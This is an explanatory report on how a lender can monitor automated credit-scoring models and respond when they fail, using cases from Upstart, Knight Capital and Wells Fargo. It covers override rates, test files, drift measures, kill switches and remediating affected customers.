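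To tell underwriters C and D apart, the lender needs to know what share of the model's wrong outputs each one reverses, and what share of its right outputs. C reverses 93% of the wrong outputs and about 3% of the right ones. D reverses 30% of each, so her overrides provide no information about whether the model was right.

An override rate is even harder to interpret for fraud or money-laundering alerts, where the model flags a transaction and an analyst decides whether to pursue it. Suppose 950 of a bank's 1,000 alerts are false. An analyst who closes every alert without opening it has an override rate of 100% and is right 95% of the time. Her manager may reward her for clearing the queue, but she misses all 50 real cases.

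### Test files and blind second reviews

The lender can measure both rates by planting test files, which are realistic applications whose right outcome it already knows. In one file, the software might have counted the same debt twice and wrongly recommended refusal. In another, it might have treated a yearly bonus as monthly income and recommended approval. Half the test files should contain no fault, or underwriters will learn to reverse anything that looks like a test. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

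Each of the lender's ten underwriters completes 200 reviews a month. Adding ten test files each would cost the lender $3,000 a month at $30 a review. After six months, each underwriter would have seen about 30 test files with a wrong output. If one of them reversed 18, her reversal rate would be 60%, but chance could move it by about 17 points either way. The rate for the whole team, based on 300 files, would be accurate to within about six points. The lender should therefore use the tests to judge its review process before judging individual underwriters.

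Planted files test only for the faults that someone thought to plant, and they don't show whether an underwriter can recognize an applicant who will default when the file contains no error. To test that, the lender can add old applications whose outcomes it knows and count how many of the defaulters she stops. The result is only a rough check on the assumed 50%, because she can't phone those applicants and the lender had approved all of them.

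In a blind second review, another underwriter assesses a real application without seeing the model's score or the first underwriter's decision. Suppose the first underwriters followed the model in 96 of 100 files, but the second underwriters reached the same decision as the model in only 81. Seeing the score probably changed about 15 decisions. This could be automation bias, or the score may have helped the first underwriters correct their own mistakes. To find out which, a senior underwriter has to read the files on which the two reviewers disagree and look for facts that the first one missed. Even when the reviewers agree, they may both be wrong, for example because they share a prejudice about freelancers.

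### Reading overrides with outcomes and time

The lender can eventually check some real overrides against repayments. Suppose that in one year its underwriters approve 400 applicants whom the model would have refused. The model estimates an average default probability of 13% for this group, so it predicts 52 defaults and an average loss of $180 a loan. If only 32 default, the loans earn an average of $120 each before the cost of review, and the underwriters have probably found something the model missed. Sixty defaults would be more than the model predicted and would suggest that the underwriters' extra judgment had not helped.

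A lender can score its underwriters only on the loans they approve, unless it also approves a random sample of the people they would refuse. If it scores them only on approved loans, they can improve their record by refusing everyone who looks doubtful.

Time per case can be short enough to prove that a review did not happen, and Cigna's reported times come close to that, but it can't prove that a review was good. The lender should look at the spread of times as well as the average, because 100 reviews of 85 minutes and 100 of five minutes average 45 minutes. It should also record which documents the underwriter opened. A strict minimum time is easy to defeat, because an underwriter can leave a file open without reading it. The lender would do better to use short times to choose cases for a blind second review.

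When the results are poor, the lender should check the underwriters' caseload, information and targets before it blames them. It should also recalculate the referral band using the rates it has measured and stop reviewing applicants who fall outside the new band.

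## How can a firm notice a result it did not anticipate?

The online lender's software decides about 5,500 of its 10,000 monthly applications without an underwriter, so underwriters cannot catch mistakes in them. Some of those decisions will have unanticipated results, meaning results for which the lender has no rule, test or owner. A default by a borrower with an estimated 8% chance of defaulting is anticipated, because the lender expects eight of every 100 such borrowers to default. But if the lender refuses an applicant because she has just paid off a credit card, and nobody foresaw that its rules could do this, the result is unanticipated.

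### Five causes

| Cause | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs unlike the training data | A farmer applies in October, just after the harvest payment that makes up most of her year's income. The model, trained on salaried employees, treats it as her monthly pay | Far too low |
| Drift | Rents rise sharply, and borrowers with a 5% estimate start to default at a rate of 9% | None, although the risk has changed |
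| A fault in upstream data | The credit bureau starts leaving a field blank, and the lender's software reads the blank as "no missed payments" | Too low for many applicants at once |
| A correct score and a bad policy rule | An applicant pays off and closes a card, and her estimate correctly falls from 6% to 4%. A rule then refuses her because she has fewer than two open accounts | None |
| Use beyond the approved purpose | The collections team uses the application score to decide which late borrowers to phone | None, but nobody has tested it on people who are already behind |

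Equifax's wrong scores in 2022 were a fault in data that lenders received from outside. Use of a score beyond its approved purpose is harder to spot, because the team using it, such as collections, may think it is only reading a column from a database. The lender can find such uses by checking which teams' software reads the scores. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies recommend further analysing any new use and its limitations, and reviewing whether the existing controls still suit it.

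People outside a firm can misuse its figures too. Upstart, an American company whose AI models approve and price loans funded by banks and investors, publishes an index of how much the economy is adding to its borrowers' defaults. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) warns that investors and lending partners may misuse the index. Upstart calculates it from its own personal loans, so it may not suit other products or other lenders' borrowers.

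### Why a confident score is no protection

The lender sends an application to an underwriter when the estimated probability of default is between 3.3% and 15.7%. An unusual input can push an estimate out of this band altogether. Suppose the lender uses logistic regression, which adds up the effect of each input on the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)). Each extra $1,000 of monthly income lowers the log-odds by 0.1. An applicant who earns $5,000 a month has a 20% probability of default, so her log-odds are −1.39. A fault in the online form then adds a zero to her income. The extra $45,000 lowers her log-odds by 4.5, to −5.89, and her estimate becomes

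p = 1 / (1 + e^5.89) = 0.3%

The lender would have refused her automatically at 20%, but it approves her automatically at 0.3%. No underwriter sees the file in either case. The software predicts a $583 profit on a loan that should lose $600. Requiring 99% confidence would not have stopped the approval.

Gradient boosting fails differently. Its decision trees divide applicants by tests such as "is monthly income above $12,000?", so they may treat an income of $50,000 exactly like one of $13,000. The estimate then looks ordinary even though the training data contained no such income. A low score means that the applicant's inputs match a pattern the model learned from people who repaid, but this doesn't show that the pattern applies to her.

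A confidence threshold is no better at finding the bad policy rule, because there the score is right.

### Checking the inputs

The cheapest defence is to check each input before the model uses it. The lender can record the range of values in its training data and send any application outside that range to an underwriter. A limit of $25,000 on monthly income would have caught the extra zero.

The lender should also monitor the inputs across all applications. If the bureau normally leaves a field blank for 3% of applicants, about ten of a day's 330 applications should have a blank. Sixty blanks in one day would point to a fault in the feed, months before any of those borrowers could default. But a wrong value that looks plausible will pass. For example, a range check will not find the error if the bureau reports that an applicant's oldest account is four years old when it is nine.

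Range checks also miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose an applicant's income is two standard deviations above average and her rent is two below. Neither figure is especially rare, but if income and rent usually rise together, the combination is. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this. For two inputs, x and y, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with a correlation of r, it is

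D = √[(x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)]

If the correlation between income and rent is 0.8, an applicant whose income and rent are both two standard deviations above average has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. An applicant whose income is two standard deviations above average but whose rent is two below has a distance of 6.3. She may live with her parents or may have invented her income, and the model has few similar borrowers to learn from. A density measure serves a similar purpose by counting how many past loans closely resemble the new application.

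The lender could refer the most distant 1% of applicants to underwriters, about 100 reviews a month at a cost of $3,000. If 300 applicants exceeded the same distance in a later month, a new type of customer would probably be arriving, perhaps through a new advertising partner. The lender should measure distance from the loans it made rather than from all past applications, because it never learned whether the people it refused would have repaid.

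An unusual applicant is not necessarily a bad risk. When a decision uses 200 inputs, she may look unusual only because of details unrelated to repayment, such as her type of phone. But a fraudster who copies a typical file will look like a typical applicant.

### The population stability index

To find drift in its applicants, the lender can compare the scores of a whole month's applicants with those of an earlier group. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI):

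PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here e is the share of applicants in a score band when the lender built the model, and a is the share now.

| Score band | Share then | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

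According to *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), a common rule of thumb is that an index below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The lender's index of about 0.06 is below the lower threshold, even though the riskiest band has grown by half, which means 1,000 more high-risk applicants a month.

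The rule of thumb also ignores sample size. Among 10,000 applicants, chance cannot plausibly explain a shift this large. But if the lender compared two groups of 100 freelancers using ten bands, chance alone would produce an average index of about 0.18. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) gives the index a standard error, so a firm can test whether a change is bigger than chance would explain.

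With a large sample, though, such a test can flag changes too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes a proposal by Du Pisanie and Visagie to test instead whether the change exceeds a size the firm has chosen. The review also points out that with any pass-or-fail threshold, a tiny change in the data can turn "stable" into "unstable". Chance can therefore decide the result near a threshold. In the 2022 simulation study of a shift with an index of about 0.25, 27.5% of the simulated data sets came out below 0.25, although the average result was above it.

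Very small bands can dominate the index. A band that grows from 0.1% of applicants to 3% adds almost 0.10, more than twice what the high-risk band in the table adds. The 2025 paper treats such cases as potential false alarms and compares the index with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit but is less sensitive to change. The online lender may prefer the alarm, since 290 extra applicants in a band that used to be almost empty could be a fraud ring.

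The choice of baseline also affects whether the index detects a gradual shift. Suppose one percentage point of applicants moves from the low-risk band to the high-risk band each month. The index never reaches 0.001 if the lender compares each month only with the one before, but it reaches 0.24 after 20 months if the lender compares each month with the original applicants.

Even a perfectly measured index shows only whether the scores have changed. If rents rise and borrowers with an estimated 5% chance of default start defaulting at a rate of 9%, the index can stay at zero.

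### Outliers, second models and complaints

In outlier analysis, a firm looks for the cases in which its model was most wrong. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies list it, with back-testing, as a way to compare a model's output with real outcomes. Suppose the lender made 1,000 loans, each with an estimated 2% chance of default, and 20 borrowers defaulted, as predicted. If ten of the 1,000 borrowers were farmers who had applied just after the harvest, and nine of them defaulted, the lender has found a serious fault in a model that is well calibrated on average.

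Analysts who compare enough groups will also find patterns that are due to chance. If they examine 200 groups and investigate any result that chance alone would produce once in 100 comparisons, they should expect about two false alarms. They should therefore check a suspected pattern on other loans before changing the model.

A second model gives a faster warning because the lender does not have to wait for outcomes. The lender could keep its old scorecard running and send an application to an underwriter whenever the two models' estimates differ by more than ten percentage points. The difference does not show which model is wrong, and if both use the same faulty bureau data, they may produce the same wrong estimate. A second model that uses bank transactions instead of bureau records would be a better check.

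Complaints can expose a bad policy rule even when every score is right. Suppose the rule about open accounts wrongly refuses 200 people a month and 2% of them complain. Those four calls are easy to miss among 300 calls about other things, so staff should record which rule caused each refusal and someone should read the totals. Complaints are much less useful for finding mistaken approvals, because people rarely complain about getting a loan.

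Employees may notice a mistaken approval first. A debt collector who phones three farmers in a week has information that no monthly index contains. The agencies' guidance encourages this kind of feedback from a model's users, but the lender has to assign someone to read it and reply. Automation also leaves fewer employees to notice problems. Upstart made 91% of its loans in the first half of 2026 without any human intervention by the company.

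### Signals that arrive before defaults

If the lender records a default when a payment is 90 days late, a fault that begins on 1 January cannot cause a recorded default until May, because the first payments are not due until February. At 6,000 approvals a month, the lender will have made 24,000 loans by then. The loans' full results take far longer to become known. In June 2026, Upstart was still forecasting that loans from the second quarter of 2023 would earn less than their target returns.

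The lender therefore has to rely on earlier signals, all of which can change for innocent reasons.

| Signal | Earliest warning | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | The same day | Different applicants, or a new advertising campaign |
| Underwriters disagree with the model more often | A few days | New underwriters |
| Missed first payments | About a month | A fault in the payment system |
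| Payments 30 days late | About two months | Layoffs at a large local employer |

The firm also needs to know how much each signal varies by chance. If it normally approves 60% of 330 daily applications, the rate can easily move five points either way, so 55% on one Monday is little evidence of a problem. Over a week, chance moves the rate by only about two points, so 55% would warrant an investigation. If 60 of 6,000 new borrowers normally miss their first payment, 90 would be well outside the usual range.

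SR 26-2 says the frequency of ongoing monitoring depends on the nature and materiality of the model and on whether new data is available, but it does not set a timetable. For the online lender, it would make sense to check inputs and approval rates every day, disagreements every week and arrears every month.

### Upstart's cautious model, 2025

A firm can easily measure a change in its approval rate but may struggle to explain it, as Upstart found in the third quarter of 2025. According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), its models had responded to signs of economic stress by approving fewer people and raising interest rates. Applications passed 2 million, the most in over three years, but the conversion rate, the share of loan inquiries that become loans, fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. Upstart (2025) reported 428,056 loans for the quarter. At the previous conversion rate, it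 would have made roughly 69,000 more.

The usual measures of model quality did not reveal the problem. Paul Gu, then the chief technology officer, said the model was better than ever at separating good borrowers from bad ones and that the loans were performing well. Both can be true of a model that rejects too many good borrowers, because the loan results don't include the people it rejects.

Upstart's executives gave more than one explanation. David Girouard, then chief executive, said the system was behaving "exactly as it was designed", but later in the call said it was "maybe overreacting". Gu attributed part of the change to sampling error. Upstart adjusts its model to recent repayments, and its borrowers are a small sample of the whole economy.

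The online lender could have the same problem. Suppose it expects 100 defaults in a month from one group of borrowers. Chance could easily produce 120. If its software treated this as a 20% rise in risk, it would raise one applicant's estimated default risk from 9% to 10.8%, and the lender would expect to lose $48 on her instead of earning $60. Gu said Upstart had since found ways to cut this measurement error by about half.

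Other lenders' results gave Upstart a rough equivalent of comparing its model with a second one. An analyst on the call noted that LendingClub and SoFi had reported strong lending that quarter. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that Upstart's loans came to $2.9 billion, against the $3.3 billion analysts expected, and that its shares fell 14.8%. A Jefferies analyst found the company's explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market. Asked about competitors, Girouard said, "we don't overrule the model". This policy stops managers from loosening standards to meet a sales target, but it also makes it harder for them to act on outside evidence that the model is wrong.

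It is still unclear how far the model overreacted. Girouard acknowledged that "we don't know false negatives", and the people Upstart refused had no chance to show whether they would have repaid it. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) describes a proposed class action in which investors allege that Upstart calibrated the model too conservatively.

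Later figures leave the question open, partly because Upstart (2026) changed how it calculates the conversion rate. Under the new method, the rate for the second quarter of 2025 was 21.0%. The rates for the first half, the fourth quarter and the full year were all 19.4%, so the third-quarter rate must have been close to 19.4% too. The fall from the second quarter to the third was therefore about half as large as first reported, but the rate had not recovered by the end of the year.

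Girouard had called the episode a "speed bump" and said the index of economic risk had since fallen. In June 2026 the company said the index was still elevated, at about 1.50, meaning defaults were about 50% above its baseline. Upstart (2026) put it at 1.49 on 3 December. The episode looks less like a brief false alarm than the executives suggested, although the conversion rate also depends on which products Upstart sells and who applies.

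A firm can separate the effect of a change in its applicants from the effect of a change in its model by rescoring this month's applicants with last month's version of the model. Suppose an online lender's approval rate falls from 60% to 55%, but the old version would have approved 58% of the new applicants. Two points of the fall come from the applicants and three from the change to the model. The lender would know within a day which part to investigate.

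### The pandemic, 2020

In 2020 banks knew that the pandemic had changed the economy, but not how this had affected their models. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) describes a Bank of England survey from that August, in which around 35% of banks said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. The survey covered 26 banks with about 88% of UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?*, so roughly nine banks reported a problem. It did not measure how much accuracy the models lost or what this cost the banks.

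Bholat and colleagues concluded that the Covid-19 crisis had caused both data drift and concept drift. In data drift, the inputs change, as when a lender suddenly receives many applications from restaurant staff who have lost their jobs. In concept drift, the same inputs predict different outcomes. Ten years as a hotel manager might have suggested a safe borrower in 2019 but not in April 2020.

Early signals of default became less reliable too. Banks had to recalibrate their models partly because of mortgage forbearance, which let borrowers reduce or postpone payments. A borrower whose payments were postponed could have no income and still show no arrears, so a lender that relied on early arrears could have believed its borrowers were becoming safer. The banks answered the survey while government support was still in place, so the 35% may not include faults that became visible later.

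A lender that trains a model on data from 2020 should flag that data. Otherwise the model could learn that people who lose their jobs keep up with their payments.

### Looking for surprises before launch

The lender can find some faults by running a new model alongside the old process for a month. The new model scores all 10,000 applications, while the old process still makes every decision. If the two disagree on 900 applications, staff can read 100 of those and may well find the farmers. The trial also tests whether the software handles real data properly. But it cannot show how people will respond to the new decisions, because fraudsters, for example, have no reason to adapt to a model that is not yet approving anyone.

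Next, the lender could let the new model decide a random 5% of applications, or 500 a month. This limits the harm from a common fault but can easily miss a rare one. A fault that affects one application in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of appearing among 500 applications, compared with more than 99% among 10,000. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. After 500 decisions without a fault, up to 0.6% of decisions could still be faulty, or up to 60 a month after a full launch.

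Upstart runs much larger trials. In June 2026 it held $540 million of loans kept mainly to test its models on new products and types of borrower. A company that keeps its test loans has a strong reason to look for errors before it sells similar loans to investors, but it can also lose a great deal of money on a trial of that size.

Stress cases test situations that may not arise during a trial, such as an empty credit bureau feed or a sudden rise in unemployment. The lender can look for clashes between scores and policy rules by taking 1,000 old applications and improving one fact in each, such as raising the applicant's income by $500, removing a missed payment or closing a paid-off card. If the final decision gets worse, someone should have to explain why. With this test, the lender would have found the rule about open accounts before it led to any refusals. A test of higher unemployment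 is less conclusive, because the lender has to guess how many people would stop paying.

The lender can also run what the psychologist Gary Klein calls a premortem. A manager asks staff to imagine that, a year after launch, the product has failed badly, and each person writes down why before anyone speaks. Debt collectors and call-centre staff should take part as well as data scientists. One of them might write, "We lent to farmers in October and they couldn't pay in March." The lender can then add a check for irregular income and name someone to run it. But people tend to imagine failures like those they have already seen, so the exercise is weakest for events that are new to everyone in the room.

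### What the lender would still miss

Upstart tells its investors that errors in its models "may not be detected prior to deployment", and SR 26-2 accepts that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. More monitoring would not remove all of that risk. If a credit bureau attaches a stranger's unpaid debt to an applicant's file, the main model, the second model and the underwriter may all rate her a bad risk, and the matching results would make the refusal look like one of the lender's most reliable decisions.

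An applicant who is wrongly refused may borrow elsewhere at a ruinous rate and never complain. Other lenders' decisions can also make the refusal look correct. Bholat and colleagues warned that banks using the same supplier and model could start to behave alike. If five lenders buy the same faulty model, an applicant wrongly refused by one will probably be refused by the other four, and each lender could take the others' refusals as confirmation. Only someone who can compare records across lenders, such as a regulator, is likely to find the fault.

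## What should happen once an unanticipated result appears?

A firm's software has to do something with every case, including those that no rule covers. Suppose the credit bureau sends the online lender an empty file for an applicant, and the lender has no policy for empty files. The software can approve the application, refuse it, hold it until more information arrives, or refer it to an underwriter. The action it takes is the lender's default action, and the effects of that action depend heavily on the product.

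| Default | $10,000 loan | $80 card payment | Insurance claim for a $3,000 car repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The lender loses $5,400 if she defaults | The bank may have to refund a fraud | The insurer may pay a false claim and struggle to recover the money |
| Refuse | She goes without, or pays more elsewhere | An honest customer can't pay for her groceries | She pays for damage she had insured |
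| Hold | She waits, and may go to another lender | Rarely possible, because the shop needs an answer in seconds | She waits without a car |
| Refer | A review costs $30, if an underwriter is free | Too slow for a person, though the bank can text her to confirm | A claims handler can phone the garage that day |

Refusing a payment can easily cost more than approving it, even though the firm pays nothing out. Suppose a bank values the harm from wrongly blocking a payment at $5. If q is the probability of fraud, approving an unfamiliar $80 payment is cheaper when $80q is less than $5(1 − q), that is, when q is below 5.9%. If 1% of ordinary payments are fraudulent, the bank should approve the unfamiliar one even if it is five times as risky. For a $5,000 transfer, the limit is only 0.1%, so the bank should hold the money and contact the customer.

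A default refusal also creates a legal problem for American lenders, which must give applicants the specific reasons for a refusal. An applicant cannot tell from "Our software did not recognize your file" what counted against her. For loans, the best default is usually to refer the application to an underwriter, or to hold it until one is free.

Putting a transaction on hold can also harm customers. From at least 2011 until October 2016, the American bank Wells Fargo used an automated system to flag accounts that might have received a fraudulent deposit. Employees reviewed the flags, and the bank typically froze the customer's whole account and any others she held. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), customers lost access to their money for an average of at least two weeks. The freezes affected more than one million customers, and the bank agreed to pay over $160 million to remedy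 this. For up to three years, the order required the bank to use a restraint short of a full freeze when that was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. For example, if a $400 cheque looks suspicious, the bank can hold the $400 and leave the customer access to her wages.

The lender should decide in the launch approval what the system does by default when an unanticipated result appears. Otherwise, an engineer will probably decide while writing the error-handling code. If he counts a blank field as zero, an applicant with an empty file will appear to have no missed payments and may get a loan. A manager who decides during an incident may be influenced by a sales target she has to meet that week. The approval should state the default action for each product, how long a hold can last and what happens when it expires.

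### Who does what

A default action handles a single unexpected case. If the lender finds that many decisions may be wrong, it needs a response that people can start before they know the cause. The roles below follow the lender's existing division of tasks.

| Step | Who acts | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the harm | Risk manager on duty | A breached limit or a credible report, even with no known cause |
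| Switch to a fallback | Head of lending, with the engineer on duty | A recent test of the fallback, and a check that it doesn't share the fault |
| Preserve records | Model owner | Inputs, scores, software versions, thresholds and actions, all with times |
| Find everyone affected | Model owner, with a validator checking the work | Past decisions rerun with the fault removed |
| Correct and compensate | Head of customer outcomes | What each person should have received, and what the mistake cost her |
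| Report | Compliance officer | The facts so far, the number of people affected and what is still uncertain |
| Amend the framework | Chief risk officer | The cause, and a test showing that the new control would have limited the harm |

Several of these steps overlap. The model owner should copy the records before an engineer repairs anything, because a repair can overwrite the evidence. The compliance officer may have to send a first report long before anyone has a complete list of affected customers.

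### Knight Capital, 2012: no procedure for stopping

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after its order-routing software sent unwanted orders to the market for about 45 minutes. The software ran conventional code, not machine learning. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, described the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

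In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 it had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and had not retested the function. During the 2012 installation, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

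When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the check that should have stopped it no longer worked. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight was left with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and about $3.15 billion in others it had sold short.

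Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not display the limit and no software enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit could have acted almost at once. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of its other trading strategies.

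The technology team had no procedure for halting the router, so it tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

The SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked adequate controls on the orders leaving its router, had not linked its firm-wide financial limits to its trading, and had no procedures to guide staff in an incident. It also concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under its market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

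The online lender receives an application about every four minutes, so it has more time than Knight did. Staff should still stop the harm before they look for the cause. The lender can also withhold money it has approved but not yet paid out, which may prevent a whole day's bad loans.

### When should someone stop the model?

A sensitive trigger stops a faulty model sooner but also stops a sound one more often. Suppose a lender normally approves 60% of its 330 daily applications. Once a year, a fault causes the model to wrongly refuse about 20 people a day, lowering the true approval rate to 54%. The lender compares two triggers and checks each one daily.

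| | Stop when approvals fall to 55% | Stop when approvals fall to 52% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | About 12 a year | About one every two years |
| Average time to catch the fault | 1.6 days | 4.4 days |
| Wrongful refusals in that time | 31 | 87 |

If each false alarm loses the lender $3,000 of business and each wrongful refusal loses it $300, the sensitive trigger costs about $45,000 a year and the one that waits for a larger fall costs about $28,000. Counting only its own losses, the lender should wait for the larger fall. If it also counts $400 of harm to each person it wrongly refuses, the totals become $58,000 and $62,000, and the sensitive trigger is better.

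The lender can improve on both by making its first response cheaper. At 55%, the risk manager could hold that day's automatic refusals, have someone read 50 of the files, and stop the model only if the refusals look wrong. If this reduced the cost of a false alarm to $500, the sensitive trigger would cost about $15,000 a year, not counting the harm to applicants. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, recommends a similar range of responses in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. He would first slow the system, then restrict what it can do, then bring in human review, and stop it only as a last resort.

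Some limits should take effect automatically. The lender approves about 200 loans a day, so its software could pause payouts after 250 approvals in a day and alert the risk manager. The lender would need to raise the limit before a large advertising campaign. It also needs a separate limit for an unusual number of refusals, because a limit on approvals doesn't protect people who are wrongly refused.

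### Why an untested fallback may fail

After the lender stops its model, it still has to decide about 330 applications a day. Its ten underwriters can review only about a fifth of them, so manual review is a fallback only for urgent cases. The old scorecard can handle all of the applications, but if it uses the same faulty bureau data, it will repeat the error. In that case, the lender may have to tell applicants to expect a delay.

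A fallback can also become unreliable while nobody is using it. The old scorecard's cut-off may be years out of date, or an engineer may have removed a field it needs. Power Peg shows how this happens, because Knight changed code that the unused function depended on and never checked whether the function still worked. Removing the new code in August 2012 was also a fallback of a kind, and it failed because nobody had confirmed that the previous version was safe.

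Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a kill switch nobody has tested in production isn't a control. The lender could test its kill switch by sending live applications through the old scorecard for one hour a month. This would affect about 14 people, and an underwriter could check every result the same day.

Tests can themselves cause losses. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test using test data. One of its trading desks was still using that data on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The lender should therefore also test the return to normal operation and have someone confirm afterwards which model and data are in use.

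### Wells Fargo's mortgage tool: finding everyone affected

Wells Fargo took years to find all the customers harmed by an error in the software that assessed mortgage modifications. A modification changes the terms of a loan, such as by lowering the payments, to help a struggling borrower keep her home. The software used fixed formulas rather than machine learning. It overstated the lawyers' fees for a foreclosure, so it sometimes treated a borrower who qualified for a modification as ineligible. Nobody charged her the inflated fees, so she had no incorrect bill to complain about.

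According to the CFPB, the bank noticed the problem in late 2013 but concluded that it did not affect anyone's ability to get a modification. The bank tried to correct the fee calculation anyway, and in March 2018 discovered that the correction had not worked. It fixed the error in April 2018, at least seven years after the error began.

The bank's count of the people affected then kept growing. Fortune's *Wells Fargo May Have Accidentally Foreclosed 400 Homes* (2018) reports the bank's disclosure in August 2018 that it had wrongly failed to offer modifications to about 625 customers and had foreclosed on about 400 of them. Three months later the figures were about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures. According to the bank's explanation, reproduced in Class Law Group's *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate* (2018), its first review covered one error, which it believed it had corrected in October 2015,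 and a wider review then found related errors that continued until April 2018.

By December 2022 the bank was compensating about 3,200 mortgage accounts. That figure covers every incorrect outcome from the process for helping struggling borrowers, so it may include milder harms than the earlier counts did, but the first estimate was still far too low. In 2021 the OCC had criticized the bank for failing to "detect, prevent, and quantify" such mistakes in time (Inman, 2021).

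The online lender can avoid the mistake of 2013 by requiring evidence before anyone declares a fault harmless. The model owner should rerun every decision with the fault removed, and a validator should check the rerun and the date the fault began. Suppose the lender believes a fault began in March. The validator could read 300 files from February. If 2% of that month's decisions were also wrong, she would almost certainly find at least one wrong decision.

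The lender should identify everyone the faulty score affected, including people who got a worse interest rate and people whom an underwriter refused because of the score. It should not rely on complaints, because some people may not know that there was a decision. For example, between 2013 and 2018, Wells Fargo wrongly recorded about 190 borrowers as dead and so never considered offering them loan modifications that required no application.

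Responding to an unanticipated result depends on records. The Federal Reserve and the other American agencies mention in SR 26-2 that documentation can help a bank continue operating and correct a faulty model. The lender needs to keep the data as it was on the day of each decision, since the credit bureau may later correct its files. For 10,000 applications a month with 200 inputs each, that is only 2 million values a month.

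### What does the lender owe them?

The lender can offer a wrongly refused applicant the original loan again and reimburse the extra interest she paid elsewhere. Someone who received a loan she could never afford needs a different remedy, such as lower payments and the removal of any default from her credit record.

Some losses are much larger than the original mistake. When Wells Fargo wrongly repossessed cars, the CFPB required it to pay the direct costs of the repossession, plus $1,500 for transport and $2,500 for other expenses. If the bank had sold a car for less than its market value, it also had to pay the difference. The order barred the bank from making customers give up legal rights in exchange for payment.

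Wells Fargo offered payments and free mediation for the mortgage errors, and PYMNTS quotes the bank as saying it had given affected customers a single person to contact. The bank first set aside $8 million, but by 2022 the cost was about $77.2 million, or an average of $24,000 an account. Class Law Group, which was suing the bank on behalf of homeowners, argued that the early offers did not make up for lost home equity and years of poor credit.

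The bank also said there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018). This may be true in some cases, because a borrower can lose her home even after a loan modification. But she can't show what would have happened without the error, and the bank made the error. It seems fairer for the bank to assume that its mistake caused the loss unless its records show otherwise.

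The public learned about the mortgage error more than four years after the bank first noticed it. The online lender's compliance officer should keep a list of the regulators she has to notify and their deadlines, so that nobody has to research the law during an incident. In her first report, she should say that the number of people affected may rise and when she will send an update. The lender should tell affected customers directly what went wrong and what they can claim.

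### Amending the framework

After the incident, the lender should write a rule for this kind of case, create a test for it and assign it an owner. It should also look for a control that would have limited the harm whatever the cause. After the disaster recovery test in 2011, Knight restricted the hours of the system involved, changed when it stopped quoting prices and added an item to a checklist. It did not consider whether a different system could also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticized Knight for responding narrowly, with changes meant to prevent the exact problem from recurring.

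A narrow response to the online form that added a zero to an applicant's income would be to repair the form. A broader response would also add range checks and limit how much the lender can pay out in a day. The chief risk officer should approve the changes only after a validator has replayed the incident, and a few variations on it, to see whether the new controls work.

### Do most banks doubt they could shut a model down?

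For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April 2026. It asked them, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" The index is the source of a widely repeated claim that most banks doubt they could shut down or explain a malfunctioning AI model, but it does not support that claim.

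Respondents named the weakest of four areas at their bank. Of these respondents, 37.83% chose regulatory reporting for AI failures, 34.35% chose kill-switch protocols, and the rest chose customer remediation or preparedness for adversarial attacks. They had to choose one even if their bank was excellent at all four. The survey question did not measure whether the bank could stop a model or explain it.

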